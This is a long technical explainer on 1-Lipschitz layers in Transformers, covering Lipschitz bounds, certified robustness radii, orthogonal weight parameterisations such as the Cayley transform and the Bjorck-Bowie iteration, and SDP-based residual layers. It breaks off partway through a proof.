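# 1-Lipschitz layers in Transformers: orthogonal layers, SDP-based layers and unconstrained attention

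## Lipschitz constants and the parts of a Transformer

A Lipschitz constant bounds how much a function's output can change when its input changes. If the constant is 3, any two inputs that are 1 apart have outputs at most 3 apart. It is named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who used this kind of bound to show when a differential equation has a unique solution. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the recent use of Lipschitz constants for neural networks to the discovery, a little over a decade ago, that an image classifier can change its answer after a perturbation too small for a person to see.

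The Transformer, the neural network architecture behind today's language models and many image models, is a stack of near-identical blocks. Each block mixes information between the parts of the input through attention, then processes each part separately. Much of a block can consist of 1-Lipschitz layers, which never increase the distance between two inputs. Such layers include orthogonal layers, whose weight matrices have all singular values equal to 1, and SDP-based Lipschitz layers, which *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) derives from a condition in semidefinite programming. Standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so a Transformer that combines it with 1-Lipschitz layers is only partly constrained. How much this partial constraint helps depends on how the layers' Lipschitz constants combine.

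### Global and local constants

A number L is a Lipschitz bound for a function f if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest such L, and any larger value is an upper bound. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) stress this difference in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* because the exact constant of a trained network is hard to compute, so researchers usually settle for a bound. A network with a bound of 1,000 may well have a constant of 5. Both numbers also depend on the norm used to measure length, which here is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

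A Lipschitz constant is global if the inequality holds for all inputs, and local if it holds for x and y in a stated set. For example, f(x) = x² has local constant 2R on the interval from −R to R, because |x² − y²| = |x + y| · |x − y| and |x + y| is at most 2R. This constant grows without limit as R grows, so f has no global Lipschitz constant. Attention also multiplies functions of its input together, which causes a similar problem.

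The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer, f(x) = Wx + b, is the spectral norm of W, which is its largest singular value. The bias b cancels in the difference between two outputs, so it has no effect. The singular values are the factors by which W stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. A matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and shrinks a thousand others by half still has constant 3, because the constant is set by the largest stretch, not the typical one. Software often estimates the spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose until the vector lines up with the most stretched direction. Brau and colleagues point out that this estimate approaches the true value from below, so a program that stops early underestimates the constant, and any guarantee it computes from the estimate is too strong.

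Activation functions, the simple nonlinearities between linear layers, also have Lipschitz constants. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a constant of about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in Transformers. By this count, two orthogonal matrices with a ReLU between them form a 1-Lipschitz layer, but the layer is not quite 1-Lipschitz if a GELU replaces the ReLU.

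### Chains and sums of layers

If one layer f feeds another layer g, their constants multiply:

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L_g ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L_g L_f ‖x − y‖.

A chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is therefore 1-Lipschitz at any depth, which is the main reason to use the constant 1. With local constants, the rule holds only if the outputs of f lie in the set on which the constant of g holds. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) needs this condition because its attention layers have only a local constant, while its feed-forward layers have a global one. It therefore defines every attention layer with an input domain and an output domain.

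Transformers also contain residual sums, in which a layer's output is added back to its input. If f has constant L, the triangle inequality gives

‖x + f(x) − y − f(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + L) ‖x − y‖.

If a branch f is 1-Lipschitz, the triangle inequality gives a bound of 2 on the Lipschitz constant of the residual sum x + f(x). These bounds multiply across layers, so twelve blocks with two residual sums each give 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. The bound of 2 is exact when f(x) = x, since the sum is then 2x. It can also be loose, because the triangle inequality adds the constants of the two terms even when the terms cancel. For example, when f(x) = −x, the sum is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0.

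Training strongly affects how loose such bounds are. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) combined layer-by-layer bounds for a small image classifier and compared the result with the steepest slope they could find by search. After ordinary training, the bound was about 40 times that slope. When they included the bound in the training loss to keep it small relative to the gaps between the network's scores, the ratio fell to about 1.4.

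### One Transformer block, in order

A Transformer splits its input into n tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and represents each token as a vector of d numbers. These vectors are the rows of the n × d token matrix X. A common form of the Transformer block transforms X as follows.

1. Layer normalisation takes each token separately, subtracts the mean of its d entries, and divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is the variance of the entries and ε is a small positive number. It then rescales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. Call the result Z.
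2. Three weight matrices produce queries Q = ZW_Q, keys K = ZW_K and values V = ZW_V.
3. The inner product of every query with every key, divided by the square root of the key length, gives an n by n table of scores. A softmax turns each row of the table into positive weights that sum to 1.
4. Each token receives the average of all the value vectors, under the weights in its row.
5. Several such "heads" work in parallel with their own matrices. The block joins their outputs side by side and multiplies by an output projection W_O.
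6. A residual sum adds the result to X.
7. After a second normalisation, a feed-forward block sends each token x to W₂ s(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where s is an activation such as ReLU or GELU.
8. A second residual sum adds this to the output of step 6.

The original Transformer of 2017 normalised after each residual sum instead of before it, but the rules for combining constants apply either way.

To speak of constants for such a block one needs a distance between token matrices. The usual choice is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Its square is simply the sum of the squared lengths of the rows, and that makes it convenient for layers that treat tokens one at a time. Suppose a map f with constant L acts on every row separately. Then

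Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(yᵢ)‖² ≤ L² Σ ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖²,

where the sums run over the n tokens. Taking square roots shows that the map on the whole matrix has constant at most L as well. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove the general version, in which each block of the input may even have its own function. The number of tokens drops out, so a feed-forward block that is 1-Lipschitz for one token is 1-Lipschitz for ten thousand. The same goes for multiplication by W_Q or W_O, whose constant on the token matrix is the spectral norm of the weight matrix. Steps 3 and 4 are the only ones in which one token affects another, and there the argument fails, since every output row depends on every input row.

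When two functions with Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂ read the *same* input, concatenating their outputs gives a function with constant at most √(L₁² + L₂²). Twelve attention heads with constant 1 each therefore have a joint constant of at most √12, or about 3.5.

Layer normalisation also acts on each token separately, and whether it is Lipschitz depends on ε, the small constant added to the variance. Luo and colleagues omit ε from their formula and write that layer normalisation is not Lipschitz, because its gain grows without limit as the entries of a token become equal. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that it is Lipschitz, and *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) relies on a proof to the same effect. With ε included and no learned rescaling, the largest gain is 1/√ε, which occurs at a token whose entries are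 all equal. For ε = 0.00001, a common setting, that is about 316, so a single normalisation is enough to make an otherwise tight bound loose. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) finds that standard layer normalisation can substantially increase a network's sensitivity, and its theory depends on this, so the effect is not only an artefact of worst-case bounds.

### From a constant to a certified radius

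Why want a small constant at all? For a classifier, the most direct answer is a guarantee about individual predictions. Let F(x) be the vector of class scores, before any final softmax, and let L be a Lipschitz bound for F. The margin M is the gap between the highest score, for class c say, and the second highest. Now add a perturbation δ to the input and compare class c with any rival class j. The gap between them was at least M. It changes by the inner product of F(x + δ) − F(x) with a vector that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2, and F(x + δ) − F(x) has length at most L‖δ‖, so the gap shrinks by at most √2 L‖δ‖. Class c stays on top as long as

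‖δ‖ < M / (√2 L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues gave an early statement of it, and Luo and colleagues proved a version for other norms. With a margin of 1.4, the radius is 1.4/1.414, or about 0.99, when L = 1, and about 0.0099 when L = 100. Once L is known, computing the certificate takes one run of the network.

The margin alone is not a measure of robustness, because it depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both the margin and L by 100, so the radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. On one photograph, an ordinary residual network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz classifier had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

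The argument also works with a local Lipschitz constant. If L holds only for inputs within distance r of x, the argument covers only perturbations shorter than r, so the certified radius is the smaller of r and M / (√2 L).

Improving L would not remove all the certificate's limits. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so a classifier that is confidently wrong at x stays wrong throughout the radius. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the network's prediction is correct and certified at a stated radius. For text, another limit is that the radius applies to the token vectors, whereas a person editing a sentence replaces or inserts whole words. Replacing a word moves a row of X by a jump of fixed size, and inserting one changes n, so the Frobenius distance is no longer defined. Luo and colleagues describe a text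 classifier with a constant for edit distance instead, which counts inserted, deleted and replaced characters, but the classifier is a convolutional network, not a Transformer.

### Three things "low sensitivity" can mean

A claim that a network has low sensitivity may refer to a proved bound, a measured response to attacks, or stable training. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

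A proved bound covers every perturbation within the radius, including untested ones. However, the proof assumes exact real arithmetic, which deployed code only approximates by rounding. Brau and colleagues report on an audit that found exploitable errors in the reference code of one certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, but there were adversarial examples within that radius.

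An attack test searches for a small perturbation that changes the prediction. The size of any such perturbation is an upper bound on the true safe distance. A failed search does not prove that no such perturbation exists, since a better search may find one. Newhouse and colleagues ran an attack test on two small CIFAR-10 networks, both about 45% accurate on clean images, with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. Over 2,000 test images, the network with the smaller bound stayed more accurate as the perturbations grew. The result supports a link between low Lipschitz bounds and resistance to attack. The ratio of the two bounds, about 500, does not measure how much more fragile the second network is, because both are upper bounds and either may be loose.

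The gap between certificates and attacks can be large. In Tsuzuku and colleagues' ordinarily trained classifier, the median certified radius was 0.012, while the median successful attack needed a perturbation of 0.97, about 80 times as large. After margin training, the median certified radius rose to 1.02, and the typical attack was only about 1.7 times as large as the certificate, so most of the earlier gap came from a poor bound rather than a weak attack.

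Stable training depends on how much the output moves when an optimiser changes the weights by one step, while certification depends on how much it moves when the input changes. Newhouse and colleagues show how the two are linked mathematically. If a weight change in an early layer shifts that layer's output by some distance, the final output shifts by at most that distance times the Lipschitz constant of all the later layers. Small constants therefore help to keep training stable. But a network can train smoothly with a Lipschitz bound far too large to certify anything, and so far this has been the more common outcome for Transformers. Brau and colleagues know of no Transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they judge the existing Lipschitz designs better suited to stable training than to certification.

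## How orthogonal layers are built

Spectral normalisation, which divides the weight matrix by its spectral norm, takes the least computation of any way to make a linear layer 1-Lipschitz. It sets the largest singular value to 1 but leaves the smaller ones free, and the shrinkage they cause compounds with depth. Designers use orthogonal layers to avoid this by fixing every singular value at 1, although this takes more computation and restricts the weights further.

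### Why every singular value should be 1

Suppose a weight matrix has singular values 1 and 0.9. A signal along the weaker direction loses a tenth of its length. If a network has 24 such matrices and their weak directions line up, only 0.9²⁴, or about 8%, of that length remains. Gradients shrink in the same way, because backpropagation multiplies them by the transposed matrices, which have the same singular values. A square orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every signal and gradient, so neither shrinks as more such matrices are added. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (Trockman and Kolter, 2021) draws the same contrast between orthogonal layers and layers that are merely Lipschitz-constrained.

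Certification gives a second reason. In a two-class network where the sign of a single score decides the class, the best possible certificate at an input is its distance to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues point out that the gradient of this distance with respect to the input has length exactly 1 almost everywhere. Wherever the score of a 1-Lipschitz network has a shorter gradient, the score grows more slowly than the distance, so the certificate is smaller than it could be.

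Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) show in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that a network can reach gradient length 1 only if no layer shortens the gradient during backpropagation. They also prove that if a single-output network has weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1 and a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, one can replace each matrix with one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function. Requiring orthogonality therefore doesn't rule out any function that such a network can represent. *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on large certified image classifiers, adds some empirical support, reporting that several 1-Lipschitz layers that do not force orthogonality, including SDP-based layers, are nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

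For other targets, the restriction has drawbacks. A square orthogonal matrix can only rotate and reflect, so it cannot stretch a direction that carries useful information or shrink one that carries noise, as an ordinary weight matrix can. A learned scalar in front of the matrix does not help, since it rescales all directions by the same factor. The restriction also removes about half of the free parameters, leaving d(d − 1)/2 of the d² in an ordinary d × d matrix. The theorem assumes that every layer satisfies the constraint, so it is only weak evidence that orthogonal matrices suit a Transformer whose attention does not satisfy it.

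### Rectangular matrices

Many matrices in a Transformer are not square. The first matrix of a feed-forward block widens each token's vector, commonly fourfold, and the second narrows it again. For an m × n matrix W, the condition that all singular values equal 1 takes one of two forms.

- If W is tall (m ≥ n), its columns are orthonormal, so WᵀW = I. Then ‖Wx‖ = ‖x‖ for every x, and the layer preserves all distances.
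- If W is wide (m ≤ n), its rows are orthonormal, so WWᵀ = I. The layer keeps the length of any vector in the span of its rows and sends everything perpendicular to that span to zero.

Luo and colleagues prove both cases. In a feed-forward block with fourfold widening, the second matrix therefore maps three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions to zero, so it is 1-Lipschitz but does not preserve norms. A simple way to build either shape is to construct a square orthogonal matrix of the larger size and cut off the surplus rows or columns. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*.

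### The Cayley transform

Ordinary gradient descent on the weight matrix W would break orthogonality at the first step. Most constructions avoid this by training an unrestricted matrix θ and computing W = Φ(θ), where the map Φ turns any matrix into an orthogonal one. The optimiser updates θ as usual, and backpropagation runs through Φ.

The Cayley transform begins with the skew-symmetric matrix A = θ − θᵀ, for which Aᵀ = −A, and computes

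Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists. For a skew-symmetric A, xᵀAx = 0, so xᵀ(I + A)x = ‖x‖², and (I + A)x can be zero only if x is. To check orthogonality, write Qᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). Then

QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = I,

because I + A and I − A commute.

For a 2 × 2 example, let A have rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). Then I − A has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1), and (I + A)⁻¹ equals (I − A)/1.25. Their product Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Each row has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and Q rotates the plane by about 53 degrees.

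With a in place of 0.5, the angle is 2 arctan(a). The rotation can get arbitrarily close to a half turn, but only with very large a, and no finite a reaches it. More generally, the Cayley transform cannot produce any orthogonal matrix that has −1 as an eigenvalue, meaning one that exactly reverses some direction.

A variant handles tall matrices directly. *LipKernel* (2024), a paper on Lipschitz-bounded convolutional networks, takes a square matrix Y and a second matrix Z with the same number of columns, sets M = Y − Yᵀ + ZᵀZ, and stacks the two blocks

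U = (I + M)⁻¹(I − M) and V = 2Z(I + M)⁻¹.

The stacked matrix has orthonormal columns because UᵀU + VᵀV = I. If Y and Z are scalars and Z = 0.5, its two entries are again 0.6 and 0.8.

### The matrix exponential

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix,

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …,

is orthogonal because its transpose is exp(−A), which is its inverse. For the 2 × 2 matrix above, it gives a rotation by 0.5 radians, with entries of about 0.88 and 0.48.

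The exponential of a real skew-symmetric matrix A is always a rotation, so it cannot reach every orthogonal matrix. The determinant of exp(A) is e raised to the trace of A, and that trace is 0, so the determinant is always 1, while a mirror reflection has determinant −1. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) correctly state this limit in *Orthogonium*, a software library of orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz layers. *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework* (2021) instead claims that the exponential reaches all orthogonal matrices exactly, and gives this as the reason for preferring it to other maps. That broader claim does hold for complex matrices.

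Software adds up only the first few terms of the series. Boissin and colleagues first divide A by its spectral norm to keep the powers from overflowing. The largest rotation in any plane is then exactly 1 radian, or about 57 degrees, so their algorithm as printed cannot produce larger rotations. In the plane with that rotation, stopping the sum at A² gives a singular value of √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.118. Stopping at A³ gives 0.972, and stopping at A⁵ gives 1.0009. A truncated exponential can therefore have a singular value above 1, which makes the certificate invalid.

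### The polar factor and the Björck-Bowie iteration

Any matrix θ of full rank has a nearest orthogonal matrix, its polar factor θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2), which keeps the singular vectors of θ and sets every singular value to 1. The difficult part is computing the inverse square root.

The Björck-Bowie iteration, published in 1971, approximates the polar factor using only matrix products, which suit graphics processors well. In its common form it starts from W₀ = θ and repeats

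Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ (I + ½(I − WₖᵀWₖ)).

Each step keeps the singular vectors unchanged and maps every singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98, and a fourth step would bring it to 0.999. With only three steps, the layer shrinks inputs along that direction by about 2.5%. If 24 layers in a row each shrank the signal by that much, about 55% of it would remain.

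Small singular values take far longer to converge, since a step multiplies values near zero by only about 1.5. A value of 0.01 is only 0.034 after three steps and needs fourteen to pass 0.999. This fits the step counts used in practice. Anil and colleagues ran two or three steps per forward pass during training and 15 or more at the end, and *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) gives about 3 and 15 as typical. Boissin and colleagues give 12 to 25 as the number needed for convergence.

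If the Björck-Bowie iteration starts with singular values between 0 and 1, stopping it early still gives a 1-Lipschitz layer, though not quite an orthogonal one. Each step maps a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2, which never exceeds 1 on that range. Singular values above √5 grow without limit, so Orthogonium can first divide the matrix by a power-iteration estimate of its spectral norm. Power iteration tends to underestimate the norm, but a small error hardly matters here. If the largest singular value is 1.05 after the division, one Björck-Bowie step brings it to 0.996, whereas spectral normalisation alone would leave it at 1.05.

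The Cholesky factorisation θᵀθ = LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular, also gives an orthogonal matrix without iteration. The matrix θL⁻ᵀ has orthonormal columns, though it is usually not the polar factor. Orthogonium applies the same idea to the rows, and adds a small multiple ε of the identity before factorising so that the factorisation cannot fail. A singular value s of the original matrix then becomes s/√(s² + ε) instead of 1. This is below 1, so the layer is again still 1-Lipschitz, but the error is large for directions in which s² is no bigger than ε.

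### Block reflectors

Lai and colleagues build an orthogonal m × m matrix from a narrower m × n matrix V of rank n:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects onto the space spanned by the columns of V. Subtracting twice this projection from the identity gives W, which reverses every vector in that space and leaves every perpendicular vector unchanged. W therefore has n eigenvalues equal to −1 and m − n equal to 1. If V is square and invertible, its columns span the whole space and W equals −I whatever the parameters are, so n must be smaller than m.

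The construction is exact up to rounding and requires inverting only an n × n matrix. However, it produces only symmetric orthogonal matrices, so a single layer cannot produce the rotation with entries 0.6 and 0.8, although two reflections in succession can. Every block reflector has −1 as an eigenvalue, so the Cayley transform cannot produce any of them.

The choice of n affects training speed more than accuracy. When Lai and colleagues raised n from m/8 to 3m/4 in one of their networks on the CIFAR-100 image dataset, training time per epoch rose from 1.57 to 3.75 minutes, while accuracy on clean images stayed between 52.8% and 54.1%.

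### Moving along the manifold

A different approach drops the map Φ and trains W itself with an optimiser that never leaves the set of orthogonal matrices. This set is a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices. An ordinary gradient step follows a straight line and so leaves it. Brau and colleagues describe the remedy for a square W with loss gradient G:

1. Compute S = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW), the skew-symmetric part of WᵀG. This keeps only the part of the gradient that points along the manifold.
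2. Replace W by W exp(−αS), where α is the step size. The exponential is orthogonal because S is skew-symmetric, and a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal.

A retraction is a rule, like the exponential in step 2, that maps a step back onto the manifold. Alternatives to the exponential include the Cayley transform, or taking an ordinary gradient step and replacing the result with its polar factor. *LipNeXt* notes that Cayley retractions require computationally intensive matrix inversions and that the exponential can be approximated with less computation. The exponential and the Cayley transform never change the sign of the determinant, so a matrix that starts as a rotation stays one.

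Such a network has the same forward pass as a plain network, and training it doesn't require backpropagating through a map. However, it needs a non-standard optimiser, whereas a parameterised layer works with any standard one.

### Cost, caching and exactness

The table compares the methods for a d × d matrix.

| Method | Main work per training step | Error | Matrices it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
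| Cayley | one d × d inverse | rounding only | those without eigenvalue −1 |
| Exponential | one product per term | truncation, can exceed 1 | rotations |
| Björck-Bowie | two products per iteration | truncation, stays below 1 | all |
| Polar factor by Newton's method | three products per iteration | can fail to converge | all |
| Cholesky | one factorisation and one triangular solve | small, from ε | all |
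| Block reflector | one n × n inverse | rounding only | symmetric ones |
| Manifold optimisation | one retraction | depends on the retraction | usually those with the starting determinant |

The differences in speed disappear after training. One computes W = Φ(θ) a last time, with the extra Björck-Bowie steps, then stores W and discards θ. From then on, the layer requires exactly as much computation as an ordinary one.

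During training, the relative overhead depends on how many tokens share the matrix W. Applying W to one token takes d² multiplications, and one matrix product takes d³. Three Björck-Bowie steps, with two products each, therefore take as many multiplications as applying W to 6d tokens, or about 6,100 tokens for d = 1,024. In a batch of 65,000 tokens, three steps add less than a tenth to the layer's forward-pass computation, and fifteen would add nearly half.

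Convolutions are harder, because orthogonalising the kernel does not make the convolution orthogonal. Several methods therefore transform the image to the frequency domain and orthogonalise one matrix per frequency. Transformers mostly avoid this problem. The layer that cuts an image into non-overlapping patches is formally a convolution, but it applies the same dense matrix to each patch.

The published speed comparisons come from convolutional networks. Lai and colleagues trained the same ten-layer network on CIFAR-100 with three kinds of orthogonal layer. The polar-factor version took about three times as long per epoch as the block-reflector version, and 4.7 times as long when they doubled the network's width. The exponential version trained about as fast as the block-reflector version but was nearly six times slower at inference, because its code recomputes the series for every input.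 Accuracy on clean images was 47.5% for the exponential, 48.6% for block reflectors and 49.1% for the polar factor. These differences are small, so speed and numerical reliability are better grounds for choosing a layer. For the dense matrices of a Transformer, Björck-Bowie and Cholesky are better choices on those grounds. Both can produce every orthogonal matrix, and their numerical errors push the layer's Lipschitz constant below 1 rather than above it.

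### Why a penalty gives no strict bound

It would be simpler to leave W unrestricted and add a penalty to the training loss:

R(W) = (β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

with the Frobenius norm. Cisse and colleagues introduced this idea in 2017 as Parseval networks. The penalty is zero exactly when WᵀW = I, so it does favour orthogonal matrices. But training minimises the sum of the penalty and the task loss, and the minimum of a sum is generally not the minimum of either part.

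For a single weight w, the penalty is (β/2)(w² − 1)², with slope 2βw(w² − 1). If β = 0.1 and the task loss falls by 0.1 for each unit increase in w, the total loss is lowest where w(w² − 1) = 0.5, at w ≈ 1.19. If the largest singular value settled at 1.19 in each of 24 layers, the product bound would be about 65 instead of 1. A larger β moves the minimum closer to 1, but no finite β makes it exactly 1.

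Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step on the penalty R alone, with step size and β both equal to ½, is exactly one Björck-Bowie step. The methods differ in where and how often the step occurs. Parseval training slightly corrects the stored weights once after each update, whereas Anil and colleagues run several steps inside the forward pass, so the network always applies the corrected matrix. With a penalty, measuring the spectral norms after training still gives a valid Lipschitz bound, but its value is not known until then. Some experiments on Transformers have used such penalties.

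### The activation between two orthogonal layers

Orthogonal matrices preserve the gradient's length, but the activations between them can shrink it. ReLU passes the gradient where its input is positive and sets it to zero where its input is negative. If each ReLU removes half of the gradient's squared length, the length is multiplied by √½ at each layer, and only 1/4,096 of it remains after 24 layers.

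Anil and colleagues consider single-output networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activations are 1-Lipschitz, increasing and applied entry by entry, like ReLU or tanh. They prove that if such a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. These networks therefore cannot represent even the absolute value |x|, whose gradient has length 1 everywhere except at 0. In their experiments, ReLU networks under a tight constraint kept most activations positive, which preserved the gradient but made the networks close to linear.

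The GroupSort activation divides the entries into groups and sorts each group instead of cutting values off. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and sends a pair (a, b) to (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Sorting only rearranges entries, so near any input without ties its derivative is a permutation matrix, which is orthogonal and therefore preserves the gradient's norm. The function is still nonlinear because the order depends on the input.

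The absolute value shows the difference between MaxMin and ReLU. Multiplying x by the column (1/√2, −1/√2), which has length 1, and applying MaxMin gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). Multiplying this by the row (1/√2, −1/√2) gives |x|. With ReLU instead, the hidden pair is |x|/√2 and 0 in some order, and the row (1/√2, 1/√2) gives only |x|/2. Recovering |x| would require a weight matrix with a norm above 1. Anil and colleagues also prove that GroupSort networks with norm-constrained weights can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function.

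GELU's slope rises above 1, peaking at about 1.13 near x = 1.4. Twelve unscaled GELUs in a chain therefore multiply the network's Lipschitz bound by 1.13¹², or about 4.3. Dividing each GELU's output by 1.13 brings its bound back to 1, but the slope for large positive inputs then falls to about 0.885, and twelve such layers shrink the gradient to about 23% of its original size.

### Numerical failures and coding errors

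The formulas above guarantee orthogonality in exact arithmetic, but Lai and colleagues show that running code can depart from it. They tested the polar-factor layer, which computes the inverse square root by Newton's method. With a standard random initialisation instead of the original identity matrix, the iteration converged to a matrix that was not orthogonal, and running 50 iterations did not help. They measured this by the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, which should be 1 and was still off after several epochs of training. They also cite earlier work which found that the truncated exponential can give layers that are not 1-Lipschitz, as the calculation above suggests.

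Other errors come from programming. Boissin and colleagues wrote automatic tests for every layer in Orthogonium. For linear layers, the tests compute the singular values and compare them with 1. For activations and nonlinear blocks, they compute the matrix of derivatives at sampled inputs and check that its spectral norm is at most 1. For blocks with trained weights, they repeat the check after ten optimiser steps.

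The tests uncovered a mistake in the original code of the HouseHolder activation, a norm-preserving relative of MaxMin. The code omitted a factor of 1/√2, which made the activation's Lipschitz constant √2 instead of 1. In a network with ten such activations, the product bound rises from 1 to 2⁵, or 32, so a certified radius computed with L = 1 could be up to 32 times larger than the bound supports. Boissin and colleagues also note that the proof for the exponential convolution layer assumes that the image wraps around at its edges, whereas the code pads it with zeros. They consider the effect on the Lipschitz constant hard to determine.

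A singular value decomposition checks a linear layer completely, up to rounding error, but derivatives at sampled inputs can reveal a violation without being able to rule one out. The tests also allow each singular value to be off by 0.0001 to 0.005, depending on the method. Over 24 layers, an excess of 0.0001 per layer raises the bound by about 0.2%, and an excess of 0.005 raises it by about 13%. A careful certificate therefore uses the product of the measured norms instead of the nominal value of 1.

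## How SDP-based Lipschitz layers are built

The Lipschitz bound for an orthogonal layer is the product of the constants of its weight matrix and its activation. This bound doesn't use the fact that activations such as ReLU never decrease as their input rises, in addition to being 1-Lipschitz. SDP-based layers use this fact to make a whole residual block 1-Lipschitz, where the triangle inequality alone would give a bound above 1.

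### LipSDP and the need for a formula

SDP-based layers grew out of LipSDP, a method that bounds the Lipschitz constant of a trained network by solving a semidefinite program (SDP). Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced it in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). A semidefinite program minimises a linear function of some unknowns while keeping a matrix built from them positive semidefinite, meaning symmetric with no negative eigenvalues.

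LipSDP requires a slope-restricted activation, here one whose difference quotients all lie between 0 and 1. Let u be the change in a neuron's input and v the resulting change in its output. Then v = su for some s between 0 and 1, so

v² ≤ uv.

Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. LipSDP looks for a number ρ and non-negative weights tᵢ, one per hidden neuron, such that

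‖W₂v‖² + 2 Σ tᵢvᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≤ ρ‖Δ‖², with u = W₁Δ,

for every input change Δ and every vector v. The sum is never negative for any v that the activation can produce, so ‖W₂v‖² ≤ ρ‖Δ‖² for those v, and √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. The condition is linear in ρ and the tᵢ, so a solver can find the smallest possible ρ.

For example, let f(x) = ReLU(2x + b) − ReLU(x + c). Multiplying the spectral norms of the two weight matrices gives √5 · √2, or about 3.16. LipSDP gives 2, with weights t₁ = 1 and t₂ = 2. This bound is exact for some biases, because the slope is 2 wherever the first neuron is active and the second is not. But when both biases are zero, f(x) is just ReLU(x), whose constant is 1. LipSDP does not use the biases, so its bound must hold for all of them. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, prove that ignoring the biases can make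 an SDP bound arbitrarily loose.

For a deeper network, LipSDP uses one large matrix inequality that covers all the hidden neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues also claimed that extra unknowns coupling pairs of neurons give tighter bounds, but that claim is false. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) and *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) both cite a published counterexample. The valid version uses a diagonal matrix with one weight per neuron.

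Solving the semidefinite program is slow. Kuang and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of a three-layer ReLU network of width 100, for which the product of spectral norms is 26.78. A faster method related to LipSDP took 4 minutes 46 seconds to lower the bound to 17.88, and they expected LipSDP to take several times longer. Rescaling the hidden neurons to minimise the product of norms gave 21.94 in 31 seconds, so rescaling alone achieved about half the improvement.

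Training is harder still, since the weights change at every step. The program is convex for fixed weights, but the set of weights that satisfy a given bound is not convex. Earlier methods kept the weights inside this set with projections or barrier terms, which Wang and Manchester report became a major bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons. A single feed-forward block with d = 1,024 and fourfold widening has 4,096 hidden neurons. Training a large network under such a bound requires a formula that always produces weights satisfying the matrix inequality.

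### The SDP condition and its proof

*A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, by Araujo, Havens and colleagues, applies the idea to one layer at a time. Let W be an m × n matrix and T an invertible n × n diagonal matrix. The SDP condition is that

T − WᵀW is positive semidefinite.

If it holds, their Theorem 1 states that two layers are 1-Lipschitz:

- the linear layer g(x) = WT^(−1/2)x + b;
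- the residual block h(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b), provided that the slopes of σ lie between 0 and 1.

In the linear case, an input change Δ produces a squared output change of ΔᵀT^(−1/2)WᵀWT^(−1/2)Δ. This is at most ‖Δ‖² because WᵀW ⪯ T, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz.

For the residual block, let Δ = x − y, let u = WᵀΔ be the change in the neurons' inputs, and let v be the change in their outputs. The proof has three steps.

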